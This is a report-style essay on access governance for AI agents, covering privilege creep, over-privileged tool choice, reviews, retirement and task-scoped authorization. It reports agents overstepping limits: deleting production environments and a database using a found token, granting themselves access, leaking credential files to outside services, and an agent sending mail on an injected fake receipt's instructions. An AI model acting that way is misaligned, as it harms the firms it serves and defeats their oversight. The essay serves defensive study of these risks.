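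Consent screens do little to slow this down. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval of every action that its permission settings covered, and they found no way to approve any in advance. In its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they could not set permissions for the browser at all. They warn that people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. Parkinson and colleagues report that users of one vendor's coding agent approved 93 per cent of its prompts. The prompts therefore stopped very little, though this doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the requests may have been reasonable.

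A user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people still grant agents too much access, although they became less willing to after an agent made mistakes. An agent that works well may therefore gain permissions faster than one that makes mistakes.

Permissions can also build up within a single task. An agent that meets a refusal halfway through may ask for another permission, and its user will probably agree in order to get the job finished. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, apply the term privilege creep to permissions that remain usable after the last step that needed them. In their example, an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message. It receives each permission when it first needs it, but nobody withdraws any. At the three steps it holds one, two and three permissions and needs only one each time, so its surplus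 adds up to 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If a task has n steps and each needs a new permission, the total is

n(n − 1)/2

or 190 for a task of 20 steps. Granting everything at the start doubles that to 380, but the extra half is access the agent has too early, not access it keeps too long.

Yu and colleagues also ran a small language model in a simulated mail system. After the model sent a legitimate message, it received a fake delivery receipt with instructions to send another to an outside address. It sent the second message in all nine runs in which it still had permission to send. No such message went out in three runs where each permission expired with its step. The test covered only one model and one task, and the expiry rule relied on the researchers knowing what each step required.

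Agents may also choose more powerful tools than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found in simulations that agents often picked a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, or switched to one after a temporary failure. According to Parkinson and colleagues, 6 of the 11 models tested chose too powerful a tool in more than 30 per cent of cases. *FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark, found a similar tendency in ordinary tasks without any attack. For example, a model asked to deal with several items might choose a tool that works across all resources instead of using a narrower one several times. This also makes the activity log less useful for right-sizing, because the log records the broad permission as used even when a narrower one would have been enough.

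Agents can also gain access through credentials stored in files. Parkinson and colleagues count everything an agent can do with any credential it can reach as part of its authority, whatever its own account allows. TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* describes a case that NordLayer, a security vendor, observed. An engineer asked a coding assistant to check some proposed changes, and the project's instructions directed it to a file containing the access token it needed. The file also held production passwords and a credential for a personnel system. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. Once, when the file was missing, it collected all the settings that the computer stores for running programs, which included more passwords. An access review of the assistant's own account would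 not have listed any of these credentials.

Teams also copy the files that configure coding agents, including rules about which commands an agent may run. A team that copies another team's configuration gets its permission settings too, much as a new employee gets a colleague's old permissions. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, searched 10,008 public repositories and reports that 10.1 per cent of configuration files were exact copies of files elsewhere. About three-quarters of the matching pairs, counting near copies, were in different organisations. However, about 80 per cent of the files counted were ordinary instructions for building and testing software, which weakens the 10.1 per cent figure as evidence about agents. Among the 6,145 agent files, 58 per cent had not changed since they were added, though half were no more than about four months old.

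Finally, a trial can turn into a live service. Suppose the supplier agent is first tested for a month on copies of last year's invoices, and its developer lets it change anything because a mistake would only spoil test data. The trial goes well, so someone connects the agent to the live ledger by changing one address in a file, and nobody checks whether the old permissions suit the new job. It is unclear how often this happens with agents, but Microsoft's old test application had kept elevated access to its corporate systems in much the same way.

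### What researchers have measured

The best counts come from public code. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,660 public repositories with configurations for coding agents. In 165 of them (6.2 per cent), the agent's settings or a skill, which is a reusable set of instructions for a particular kind of task, approved a broad class of commands in advance, such as running any Python program. They counted what the configurations declare, but what an agent can do also depends on the software that runs it and the credentials on the machine. The sample also favours projects that advertise their agent tools, so the rate inside companies could be higher or lower.

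*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 live MCP servers, or connectors, on the internet. About 30 per cent used OAuth and 29 per cent used fixed tokens or API keys. Many of the rest required no credential, and one of those let anyone who connected search more than 5,000 internal customer records. An earlier study of 2,562 connectors, *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025), found code that used the network in 1,438 and system resources in 1,237. A connector may have good reason to use both, so these counts don't show how many had more access than they needed.

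None of these studies compares the permissions that agents inside companies have with the permissions they need. The figures for companies come from surveys and vendors. Otsuka and colleagues cite survey results in which 21.9 per cent of organisations treated agents as identities in their own right and 45.6 per cent ran them on shared API keys. If that is roughly right, many firms could not tell from a log which agent did what. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved. The list can't show how often this happens without the number of agents in use, and it doesn't establish that excess access was to blame in every case.

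### Granted and ungranted access

An AI agent can do damage with access it was granted, or it can get into a system where it was granted none. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* makes a similar distinction between what an agent is allowed to do and what it is capable of doing. Access governance deals directly with granted access, because permissions can be found and removed.

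The best-known example of granted access involves Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Financial Times reported that AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that customers used in mid-December 2025. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours, according to The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times also reported that Amazon's AI tools had the permissions of a human operator and that AWS made peer review mandatory only after the incident.

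Amazon blames a misconfigured role and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It describes the disruption as extremely limited, affecting only the service customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions. It says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon says it is entirely false that a second event affected AWS.

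The two accounts disagree more about blame than about access. A repost of the Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". By Amazon's own account, an employee had too much access and an agent used it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, though a person might well have tried a smaller repair first. Amazon has not published its internal report, so outsiders can't judge how much the agent's choice contributed.

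PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database in April 2026. According to the founder's account in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, a coding agent working in a test environment ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. That volume held the live data and the backups. Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* explains that the agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token only to manage website domains, but Railway gave every token full permissions.

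Nobody at PocketOS meant to let the agent delete the database, but the access still counts as granted because Railway accepted a valid token with permission to delete. An inventory might have found the token, and Railway would have blocked the request if the token had lacked that permission. Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours. ITPro reports that Railway recovered the data, while Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* says some recent data could not be fully recovered. The two reports may describe different stages of the recovery.

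On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model opened non-public statistics on a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI was evaluating the model at the time, and that OpenAI says the model saw no personal health records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), no private account or password was involved.

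Services Australia, which runs Medicare, therefore had no account to review and no key to replace, so even a perfect access review there could have missed the agent. OpenAI learned of the access in August and emailed the government on 10 September. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, published in Information Age, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered without that email. He also told the inquiry that organisations should invest more in protecting their websites.

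The organisation running an agent has more control because it decides which networks and tools the agent can reach. Those are permissions too, and limiting them can keep an agent away from systems where it has no account. But an agent that needs the open web for its work can still try any site it finds, leaving the site's own defences to stop it. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. That total doesn't separate agents that misused access they had from agents that broke in, so it can't be used to work out how many incidents better access governance would have prevented.

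## Which governance procedures carry over to AI agents

A firm can extend most of its procedures for service accounts to its AI agents. Those that rely on a program doing the same thing every day work least well.

| Procedure | Does it carry over? | What changes for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Yes | Record the model, instructions, tools and connectors as well as the permissions |
| Ownership | Yes | Name a human sponsor who answers for the agent's purpose, as well as a technical owner |
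| Right-sizing | Only for narrow, repetitive agents | For other agents, test whether tasks still succeed without a permission |
| Access review | Yes | Review what the agent is set up to do, not each run, and review early after a change |
| Retirement | Yes | Stop new runs first, then revoke access at every connector and look for copies |

### What the inventory has to record

The nightly payment program does the same thing with its permissions until a developer changes its code. An AI agent may start behaving differently when someone rewrites its instructions or switches it to another language model, even if its permissions stay the same. Its inventory entry therefore needs more detail. For the agent that answers suppliers' questions, it might look like this:

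| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answers suppliers' questions about unpaid invoices |
| Sponsor | Head of accounts payable |
| Owner | A named engineer on the accounting system team |
| Model | Name and version, and whether the vendor can update it without notice |
| Instructions | Link to the current text, with the date of the last change |
| Tools and connectors | Read supplier mail, look up invoices, send replies |
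| Access | Its own account on the accounting system, and an OAuth grant for one shared mailbox |
| People affected | Suppliers, including sole traders |

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) advises companies that supply agents in the European Union to start with a complete inventory of each agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Legal duties there depend on what an agent does and whose rights it affects. The paper classifies an agent that processes invoices as high-risk under the EU's AI Act if it also assesses creditworthiness. Adding a sentence to the agent's instructions could therefore change its legal status, and a list of accounts and permissions would not show the change.

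The firm also has to decide what counts as one agent. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the agent configured from it, each running copy, and the authority that a person has delegated to it. All 300 agents at the invented firm might use one model, and a single agent might have many copies running at once. The sensible unit for the inventory is the agent's definition, meaning its model, instructions, tools and connectors. The definition outlasts any copy, and someone who wants to change what the agent does edits the definition.

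Firms have trouble finding all their AI agents. In PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, Pankit Desai of the security company Sequretek says that a developer can create, change or delete an agent inside a business application without involving the firm's central identity system. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, adds that agents on employees' own computers are hard to register centrally. Exports of OAuth grants and searches for agents' configuration files will find some agents. Bills from model vendors may reveal others, because even an unregistered agent has to call a model. The bills won't reveal an agent if its model runs on the employee's laptop or comes bundled with another product.

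Vendors now sell registers of AI agents' accounts, and Otsuka and colleagues describe two approaches in their survey of the market. Saviynt puts employees' accounts, machine identities and privileged access on one platform, which suits a firm willing to move its governance into a single product. RadiantOne suits a firm that has to keep several directories, because it matches records across them so that agents' accounts don't end up in lists nobody checks. Otsuka and colleagues found no single product that covered an agent's enrolment, its permissions while running and accountability for its behaviour. They also note that such tools assume a trustworthy identity already exists. If an agent signs in with an employee's password, a register of accounts will list only the employee.

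### A sponsor as well as an owner

Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a procurement agent that a team launches in a hurry on an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that it has placed orders without competition, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details while "fixing" data. The example shows why a technical owner is not enough. The engineer who runs the purchasing system can say which permission an agent needs to place an order, but the head of procurement should decide whether it may award a contract without competition.

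Bradshaw wants each agent to have a named sponsor and a bounded mandate. The sponsor should be a manager in the department whose work the agent does, and should decide what the agent is for, which actions need a person's approval and when the firm no longer needs the agent. The owner would then keep the agent's permissions in line with those decisions. At the invented firm, 50 managers sharing 300 agents would sponsor six each, which is far more manageable than the 340 non-human identities per engineer in the full inventory.

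The rules for keeping ownership up to date also apply to sponsors, when someone creates an agent and when a sponsor leaves or changes jobs. If an agent starts other agents, the same sponsor should be responsible for them, because otherwise the agent could create identities for which no person is accountable.

NIST published ten principles for agent identity on 27 October 2026 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and be traceable to whoever launched it. Knowing who launched an agent helps an investigator, but that person may be a developer who later moves to another team, so the firm should record the agent's sponsor separately.

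### Why past use is a poor guide to an agent's needs

Right-sizing assumes that an identity will need only the permissions it has already used. Sanders and Yue considered this assumption so safe for ordinary machine accounts that they left those accounts out of their test. There are two reasons to doubt it for AI agents, and they affect the usage log in opposite ways.

The access an agent needs depends on what people ask it to do. An assistant that helped with invoices in the spring may get questions about payroll in the summer because another department has heard about it. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same input can produce different outputs, so the model's choices vary too. In NIST's February paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions may not be predictable.

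A busy agent does produce a lot of evidence. At 40 runs a day, it completes 3,600 runs in 90 days. If its work stays the same and it needs a certain permission about once in 1,000 runs, the chance that the log shows at least one use is

1 − 0.999^3,600 ≈ 97%

If an employee needs a permission once every 90 days on average, a 90-day log has only a 63 per cent chance of showing it. Busy agents repeat rare tasks more often, so a log is less likely to miss them, and the danger for agents comes mostly from changes in the work. A firm can measure that danger by building a policy from one month's log and checking the next month's tasks against it. If very few tasks would have failed, the agent's needs are stable enough to try right-sizing. The firm should count tasks rather than requests, so that routine requests don't hide a task that fails for lack of one rare permission.

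Limiting an agent to the permissions it has used still leaves it with too much access if it does many different tasks, even when the usage log is accurate. Suppose each run uses three permissions, but the 3,600 runs together use 60. A policy that allows only those 60 would let every task continue, but each run would still have 57 permissions it doesn't need. Removing them requires permissions that change with the task.

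The second reason is that an agent may use a permission just because it has it. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a developer describes his team's test of an assistant whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The agent skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself, though nobody had told it to. If a platform logs refused requests, as AWS does, right-sizing software could include the permission to grant access in the agent's proposed policy even if the attempt had failed.

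Two studies from 2026 suggest that AI agents commonly choose more powerful tools than they need, at least in simulations. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, each task came with a small set of tools, any one of which was sufficient, so choosing the powerful one was clearly unnecessary. Tools in real systems often overlap only partly, so unnecessary choices are harder to identify and the rates found in simulations may not carry over.

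*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested eight models in 544 scenarios, either with no extra information, with an instruction to use the least privilege, with each tool's privilege level and cost in its description, or with both the instruction and the descriptions. A fifth version added irrelevant details in the same format to check whether any extra text would change the models' choices. Showing the privilege level reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, or 50 per cent, which implies a fall from about 39 to 19 per cent in the best case. The irrelevant details did not have this effect.

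On most of the models, though, information alone mainly delayed the switch to a more powerful tool until the agent had tried the standard ones. The delay helps because some tasks will succeed with the standard tools. It helps less with right-sizing, since one use is enough to make a permission look necessary.

An agent's many runs also make needless uses of a powerful tool likely to appear in the logs. If the agent makes this mistake once in 1,000 runs, there is again a 97 per cent chance that 90 days of logs will show it. A necessary use that is equally rare is just as likely to appear, so counting uses cannot distinguish the two. Someone has to read the record of the run and judge whether a narrower tool would have worked.

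A better method for broad agents is to remove the permission in a test environment and repeat past tasks. This is easier than with employees, who will not repeat old work for a test. If 200 representative tasks all succeed without the permission, the true failure rate is probably below 1.5 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The team should also run the tasks with the permission in place, because agents sometimes fail for other reasons, and repeat both tests when the model changes. The method's reliability depends on the choice of tasks, which should include year-end cases that a log might miss.

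Right-sizing from logs still suits agents that do one job in nearly the same way each time. An agent that sorts incoming invoices into folders is close to an ordinary program if it has few tools, its instructions rarely change and employees can't give it new tasks in conversation. The supplier agent almost qualifies, because it needs only three permissions and will use each of them constantly. But it reads email from strangers, which may contain instructions for it. If any other permission appears in its log, its owner should find out why before adding it to the policy.

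### Reviewing an agent that runs for twenty minutes

Suppose each of the invented firm's 300 agents starts 40 runs a day and each run lasts 20 minutes. The firm then has

300 × 40 = 12,000 runs a day

12,000 × 20 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 167 runs in progress at any moment

because a day has 1,440 minutes. If all the runs took place in an eight-hour working day, about 500 would be in progress at once during those hours.

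An access review starts from a snapshot, but a quarterly snapshot of running agents would capture about 167 of the quarter's 1.08 million runs, and all of them would probably have finished before the first manager opened the list. Reviewing every run is also impractical. If each run required one decision, and each decision took 8 seconds as it did for the students in Baumer and colleagues' experiment, the reviews would take about 27 hours of work every day.

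The review therefore has to cover each agent's definition and permissions. With only 300 definitions, at an hour each, a review would take 300 hours, or six hours for each of the 50 sponsors. Kurtz and Krawiecka report three questions practitioners ask about agents that would also be useful to a reviewer: what tools the agent needs for its task, what data it may process, and whether the combination of tools and data stays within the task's scope. A manager who approves permissions one by one could easily miss the last question. Sponsors may also be as reluctant to revoke access as other reviewers.

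The owner should still bring a sample of the agent's runs to the review as evidence, but a small random sample will usually miss rare problems. If an agent oversteps its purpose in 1 per cent of runs, ten random runs have a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and the owner would need about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. It makes more sense to choose runs in which a system refused a request, or the agent used a tool it rarely uses or changed something important.

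A yearly or quarterly date is also too slow for something that a developer can alter in an afternoon. In Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, warns of "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its trust and authorisation levels stay the same. Three changes should bring the review forward:

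- **A new tool or connector.** An agent with eight tools has 28 possible pairs of tools, and a ninth adds eight more. The reviewer needs to consider the new combinations as well as the tool.
- **A new model.** Models differ in how readily they reach for powerful tools, so the agent may use its existing permissions differently although the list hasn't changed.
- **New instructions.** A change in the agent's purpose can make old permissions unnecessary and put new people's data at risk.

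A change of sponsor is also a good time to review an AI agent, just as a change of owner is for a service account. If the vendor can update the model without notice, the firm should pin the model version where the contract allows it, or retest the agent on a schedule.

Fully reviewing every change would overwhelm the sponsors. If each agent's definition changes twice a month, the firm has 7,200 changes a year, and reviewing them at an hour each would take about four full-time staff. Software can compare the old and new definitions and send small wording changes to the owner for a quick check. A person should review any new tool that can change data, send messages outside the firm or grant access. Sorting changes this way can miss important ones, since deleting the single word "unpaid" can let an agent answer questions about all invoices instead of a few.

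European law may give a firm another reason to keep a history of these changes. Nannini and colleagues examine when a change in an agent's behaviour counts as a "substantial modification" under the AI Act. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Their interpretation rests partly on draft standards and concerns high-risk systems, which probably do not include the invoice-sorting agent. A firm would struggle to trace changes in behaviour without a dated record of models, instructions and tools, though the record would not account for every change.

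### Retiring an agent and its copies

The staged removal of a service account carries over well to AI agents, including the need to revoke access at each connected service. The owner first stops new runs and lets current ones finish, or ends them if she suspects misuse. An agent that acts with an employee's access may have no account of its own to delete, so revoking its grants matters most.

Inactivity is better evidence of abandonment for AI agents than for most service accounts. An agent that normally runs 40 times a day and hasn't run for two weeks has probably lost its users, and its sponsor can confirm this with a phone call. An agent built for annual work still needs the thirteen-month wait.

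Agents pose a new problem because they are easy to copy. Kantara lists this among its reasons for treating them separately, and developers already copy agents' configuration files between projects. If another team has copied the supplier agent, deleting the original leaves the copy running, possibly with the same key. An agent's owner should search for other copies of its configuration before deleting it.

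Removing leftover credentials becomes more urgent once a firm has agents, because an agent can search thousands of files in minutes and find and use a forgotten key that no employee would ever look for. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find an orphaned credential and use it to gain more access. According to Biometric Update's account of the Kantara webinar, during OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, agents found working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and shared access information with each other. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack that followed. They also exploited software flaws, so removing old credentials might not have kept them out.

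### One more account, a member of staff, or something new

People who work on agent identity disagree about how much of this requires new rules. One view is that agents are non-human identities and belong in the normal review cycle. NIST comes closest to this view in its August post, which describes shared passwords, long-lived keys and overly broad access as old problems that have returned with agents, and recommends building on existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE. This approach appeals mainly because a firm can start today. Most of the incidents involving agents' granted access also had causes that existing procedures address. For example, the PocketOS token was meant only for website domains but could delete a database.

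A service account usually supports a fixed process, but an agent chooses its own steps, which makes right-sizing its permissions from logs unreliable. NIST says agents can unpredictably try several routes to a goal. A firm that simply added agents to its list of service accounts would get the inventory right but probably trust the logs too much.

Others would manage agents more like staff. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that agents need controls equivalent to those for privileged human users, and stricter in several respects. They also describe the Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Trust Framework, in which an agent gets more autonomy as it proves trustworthy, much as an employee does during probation. The comparison with staff helps organizations decide who supervises an agent and what its job is.

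Agents can't be trusted in the same way as employees. Desai notes that an employee may recognise an action as outside her responsibilities even when her permissions allow it, and that nobody can assume the same of an agent. An employee is still the same person after a good first year, but an agent that has earned autonomy on one model may behave differently on the next, so a change of model should send it back to probation.

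The most demanding view is that agents are a new kind of identity. Otsuka and colleagues argue that designers must build identity systems for agents from first principles because extending those built for people won't produce suitable ones. Kantara first planned to extend its existing list of digital identity risks to cover agents, but decided that agents needed a separate framework because they can exist for seconds or indefinitely, have no fixed location and are easy to copy. Hushmesh, a company working on its own system of cryptographic identifiers, similarly argued in a comment on NIST's post that an agent inherits the weaknesses of whoever runs it, including their staff and key management, and that these weaknesses accumulate when agents from several organisations work together.

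Some of this argument is too broad. Otsuka and colleagues stress that a credential can verify what an agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do. The same is true of a clerk's password, and firms have managed employees for decades without being able to predict their conduct. Agents' short lives and copying are not entirely new either, since SPIFFE can already distinguish thousands of copies of one program. The argument is stronger for work that passes through several agents, because OAuth has no standard way to follow authority through every handover. Better registers and reviews will not solve this problem for a firm whose agents pass work to other companies' agents.

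These camps are partly answering different questions. A manager deciding how to list, sponsor and retire the invented firm's agents can use existing procedures with the additions above, while an engineer designing a protocol for chains of agents may well need something new. Respondents to NIST's February paper were also split. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said some wanted standards to evolve and others wanted a revolution, and that the first group was larger. That measures opinion among about 650 respondents, and companies have a reason to prefer evolution if they sell existing products and revolution if they sell new ones. SpruceID, which promotes newer kinds of digital credentials, read the same NIST paper as a sign that the US government sees agents as a new class of digital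 actor.

NIST's October tenets combine ideas from each camp. They call for each agent to have its own accountable identity, as programs do under existing practice, and for human involvement when the stakes are high. They also call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for separating what an agent may do from what it decides to try. That separation matters most for right-sizing, because it means an agent's attempts should not determine its permissions.

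The tenets are a blueprint, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all of them. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's NCCoE centre, still invites comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies have had to use for AI since a September 2026 executive order.) The centre plans to run demonstrations with commercially available products, then publish a practice guide with example designs and build details. A firm that sets up its agent register before the guide is published should keep the fields easy to change.

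## Limiting an agent's access to its task

If an agent needs a different handful of permissions for each run, periodic clean-up cannot keep its access matched to its work. Instead, the agent can start each task with almost no access, receive what that task needs and lose it when the task ends, much as an administrator does with just-in-time access. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that the Model Context Protocol already recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when necessary.

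### One request from start to finish

Suppose the clerk tells an agent to "reconcile March invoices", which means matching each invoice to a payment from the firm's bank account and listing any that don't agree. The firm's software first turns that sentence into a list of permissions. It then keeps only those that the clerk has and that the firm would ever let this agent use:

granted = proposed ∩ clerk's ∩ agent's maximum

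The symbol ∩ keeps only what appears on both lists. If the software proposes five permissions, the result might look like this:

| Proposed permission | Does the clerk have it? | May the agent ever have it? | Granted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read March invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read March supplier payments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mark an invoice as matched | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct the amount on an invoice | Yes | No | No |
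| Read payments from the payroll account | No | Yes | No |

Checking the clerk's own permissions stops her from using the agent to see data she can't open herself. The sponsor sets the agent's maximum permissions, and this sponsor wants only people to correct amounts. The calculation can still let mistakes through. If the software had also proposed access to April's invoices, the agent would have received it, because the clerk can read them and the sponsor doesn't object.

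The firm's sign-in system then issues a token that names both the clerk and the agent and lists the three permissions. The token expires after 30 minutes, and a typical run takes 20.

A separate program checks every tool call against the token. This check has to run outside the language model, because a model that follows a malicious instruction may also ignore a rule in its prompt. Nannini and colleagues likewise argue that firms should enforce limits on an agent's privileges outside the model. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common software for building agents and found that the software controlled which tools an agent had but did not authorise each call by default. An agent with a tool for reading invoices could therefore read invoices from any month. To prevent this, the check has to cover the details of a request, such as the invoice date. *Authorization Architectures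 for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that the check should limit how much data the tool returns.

When the agent finishes, the software cancels the token. Yu and colleagues treat cancellation as a separate requirement from checking each call, since a token left uncancelled would still pass every check. Some services verify a token's signature without contacting the system that issued it, so they accept a cancelled token until it expires, which is a good reason to keep token lifetimes short.

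### Which delegation standards are finished

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards, has finished the standards this example needs. Standards written specifically for agents are further from completion.

| Document | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693) | Exchanges a user's token for one that also names the agent | Finished in 2020 |
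| Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) | Adds details such as an amount or a recipient | Finished in 2023 |
| OpenID Foundation paper on identity for agentic AI | Proposals for agents that act openly on a user's behalf | A 2025 discussion paper, not a standard |
| AIMS, a draft submitted to the IETF | Combines existing standards into a design for agents | Unfinished in April 2026 |

If the clerk's agent passes part of the work to a second agent, a token issued through token exchange can list both. Under the token exchange standard, however, the earlier agent is listed only for information, and services should not use it to decide on access. Otsuka and colleagues argue that permissions should narrow at every handover, which the standard allows but does not require.

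Adding details to the request helps only if someone knows them in advance. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance. Nobody can write the amount into the token until the agent looks up the balance. The paper also points out that, under Rich Authorization Requests, each call would still need its own approval.

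The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, wants services to be able to distinguish an agent from the user it acts for. Its paper relies on a method that sends users an approval request through a separate channel, such as their phone. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people could keep up with the requests. They describe AIMS as more comprehensive, covering an agent's lifecycle as well as its credentials, but important security sections of AIMS were still unwritten.

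A firm can therefore already issue the token for the March invoices, but none of these documents describes how to turn the clerk's sentence into the list of permissions.

### Three systems that derive permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates an agent's permissions from its plan. The agent first submits the tool calls it intends to make. MiniScope looks up which OAuth permissions would allow each call, then finds the combination that covers the plan while allowing as few other operations as possible. It asks the user to approve any permission they have not already granted, and keeps their real credentials away from the agent. Permissions granted for a session expire when it ends.

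*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules for each task. A rule can restrict the details of a tool call, for instance by allowing messages only to one named colleague. The model proposes new rules as the agent learns more, and a logic solver checks whether they would allow anything the old rules did not. Progent automatically applies changes that only narrow access and, by default, requires approval for any that widen it.

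Sharma and colleagues built PAuth, which lets the services that the agent calls decide whether to allow each call. The user signs the text of her task, and each service receives a copy. A language model at the service translates the task into a short program, and ordinary software uses that program to work out the exact call to expect. In the credit card example, the card company signs the balance it reports. The bank can then check that the payment is a quarter of that balance and goes to the right account. If a call doesn't match, the bank asks the user.

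The three teams tested different things:

| | MiniScope | Progent | PAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | Computer-generated requests for ten real applications, such as Gmail and Slack | AgentDojo and ASB, two sets of simulated tasks and attacks | 100 tasks based largely on AgentDojo, and 634 calls that the tasks did not justify |
| Models | Three commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and two open ones (Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B) | GPT-4o in the main tests | GPT-4.1, with three other models on parts of the set |
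| Tasks completed | Not measured | About as many as without Progent | 71 without asking the user, or 100 after the researchers clarified the wording |
| Excess avoided | Permissions chosen by the models allowed 3 to 119 per cent more operations than MiniScope's | Successful attacks fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB | All 634 unjustified calls stopped |

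Only MiniScope's figures measure excess permissions directly. They depend on its definition of the smallest set of permissions as the one that allows the fewest operations. By that measure, permission to read ten kinds of record is worse than permission to delete two. A firm could weight deletion more heavily, which might change which set ranks as smallest.

Zhu and colleagues also applied their method to the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered, and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when permissions covering 32 would have been enough. The extra access included changing and deleting email, although the connector was advertised as only reading it. A firm can compare requested and needed permissions before it connects anything, without adopting the rest of MiniScope.

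Progent's attack figures come from a deliberately unfavourable test in which the researchers automatically approved every widening of the agent's access. Progent can therefore help even a careless user. The low rates also did not depend on the approval step, which means these particular attacks rarely misled the model writing the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's results could lead Progent to relax its rules. Requiring approval protects against this, and when a person reviewed the rules and every widening, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

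For PAuth, the 71 tasks are a better guide to ordinary use than the 100, because people rarely write requests as precisely as the researchers did. "Reconcile March invoices" would probably need rewriting too, because it leaves out which bank account to use, how large a difference matters and what to do about part-payments. The bank and the accounting system would both have to read the text of the task and run extra software, or the firm would need a trusted intermediary to do this for them. The translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task. At 12,000 runs a day, that would be $24 to $456 a day for each service.

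These results do not show which system is best. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and suggests measuring wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users as well as attacks stopped.

### Who decides what a task needs

For a monthly reconciliation, a person can write the list once as a template, with the month left blank. The agent's owner and sponsor can check it carefully because they don't have to repeat the check for every run. Templates suit work that recurs in the same form. But they have the same problem as roles: a template wide enough for every variation gives most runs more access than they need. Someone may also widen it after a failure and never narrow it again.

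The clerk could decide instead, but she probably does not know which permissions her task requires, so she would have to rely on the description in the prompt. MiniScope lets her allow access once, for the session or always. Choosing "always" saves her time but turns temporary access into standing access. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests and found that users would have to confirm between 18 and 60 per cent of them, depending on how cautious the users were. A language model generated the requests, so real use could differ.

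A model can handle requests that nobody anticipated, but it makes mistakes. In the MiniScope tests, the three commercial models chose the smallest sufficient set of permissions in 70 to 83 per cent of cases, and the two open models in 20 to 34 per cent. The models did worse when a task involved several applications. They also had the agent's plan, which is easier to work from than the clerk's sentence.

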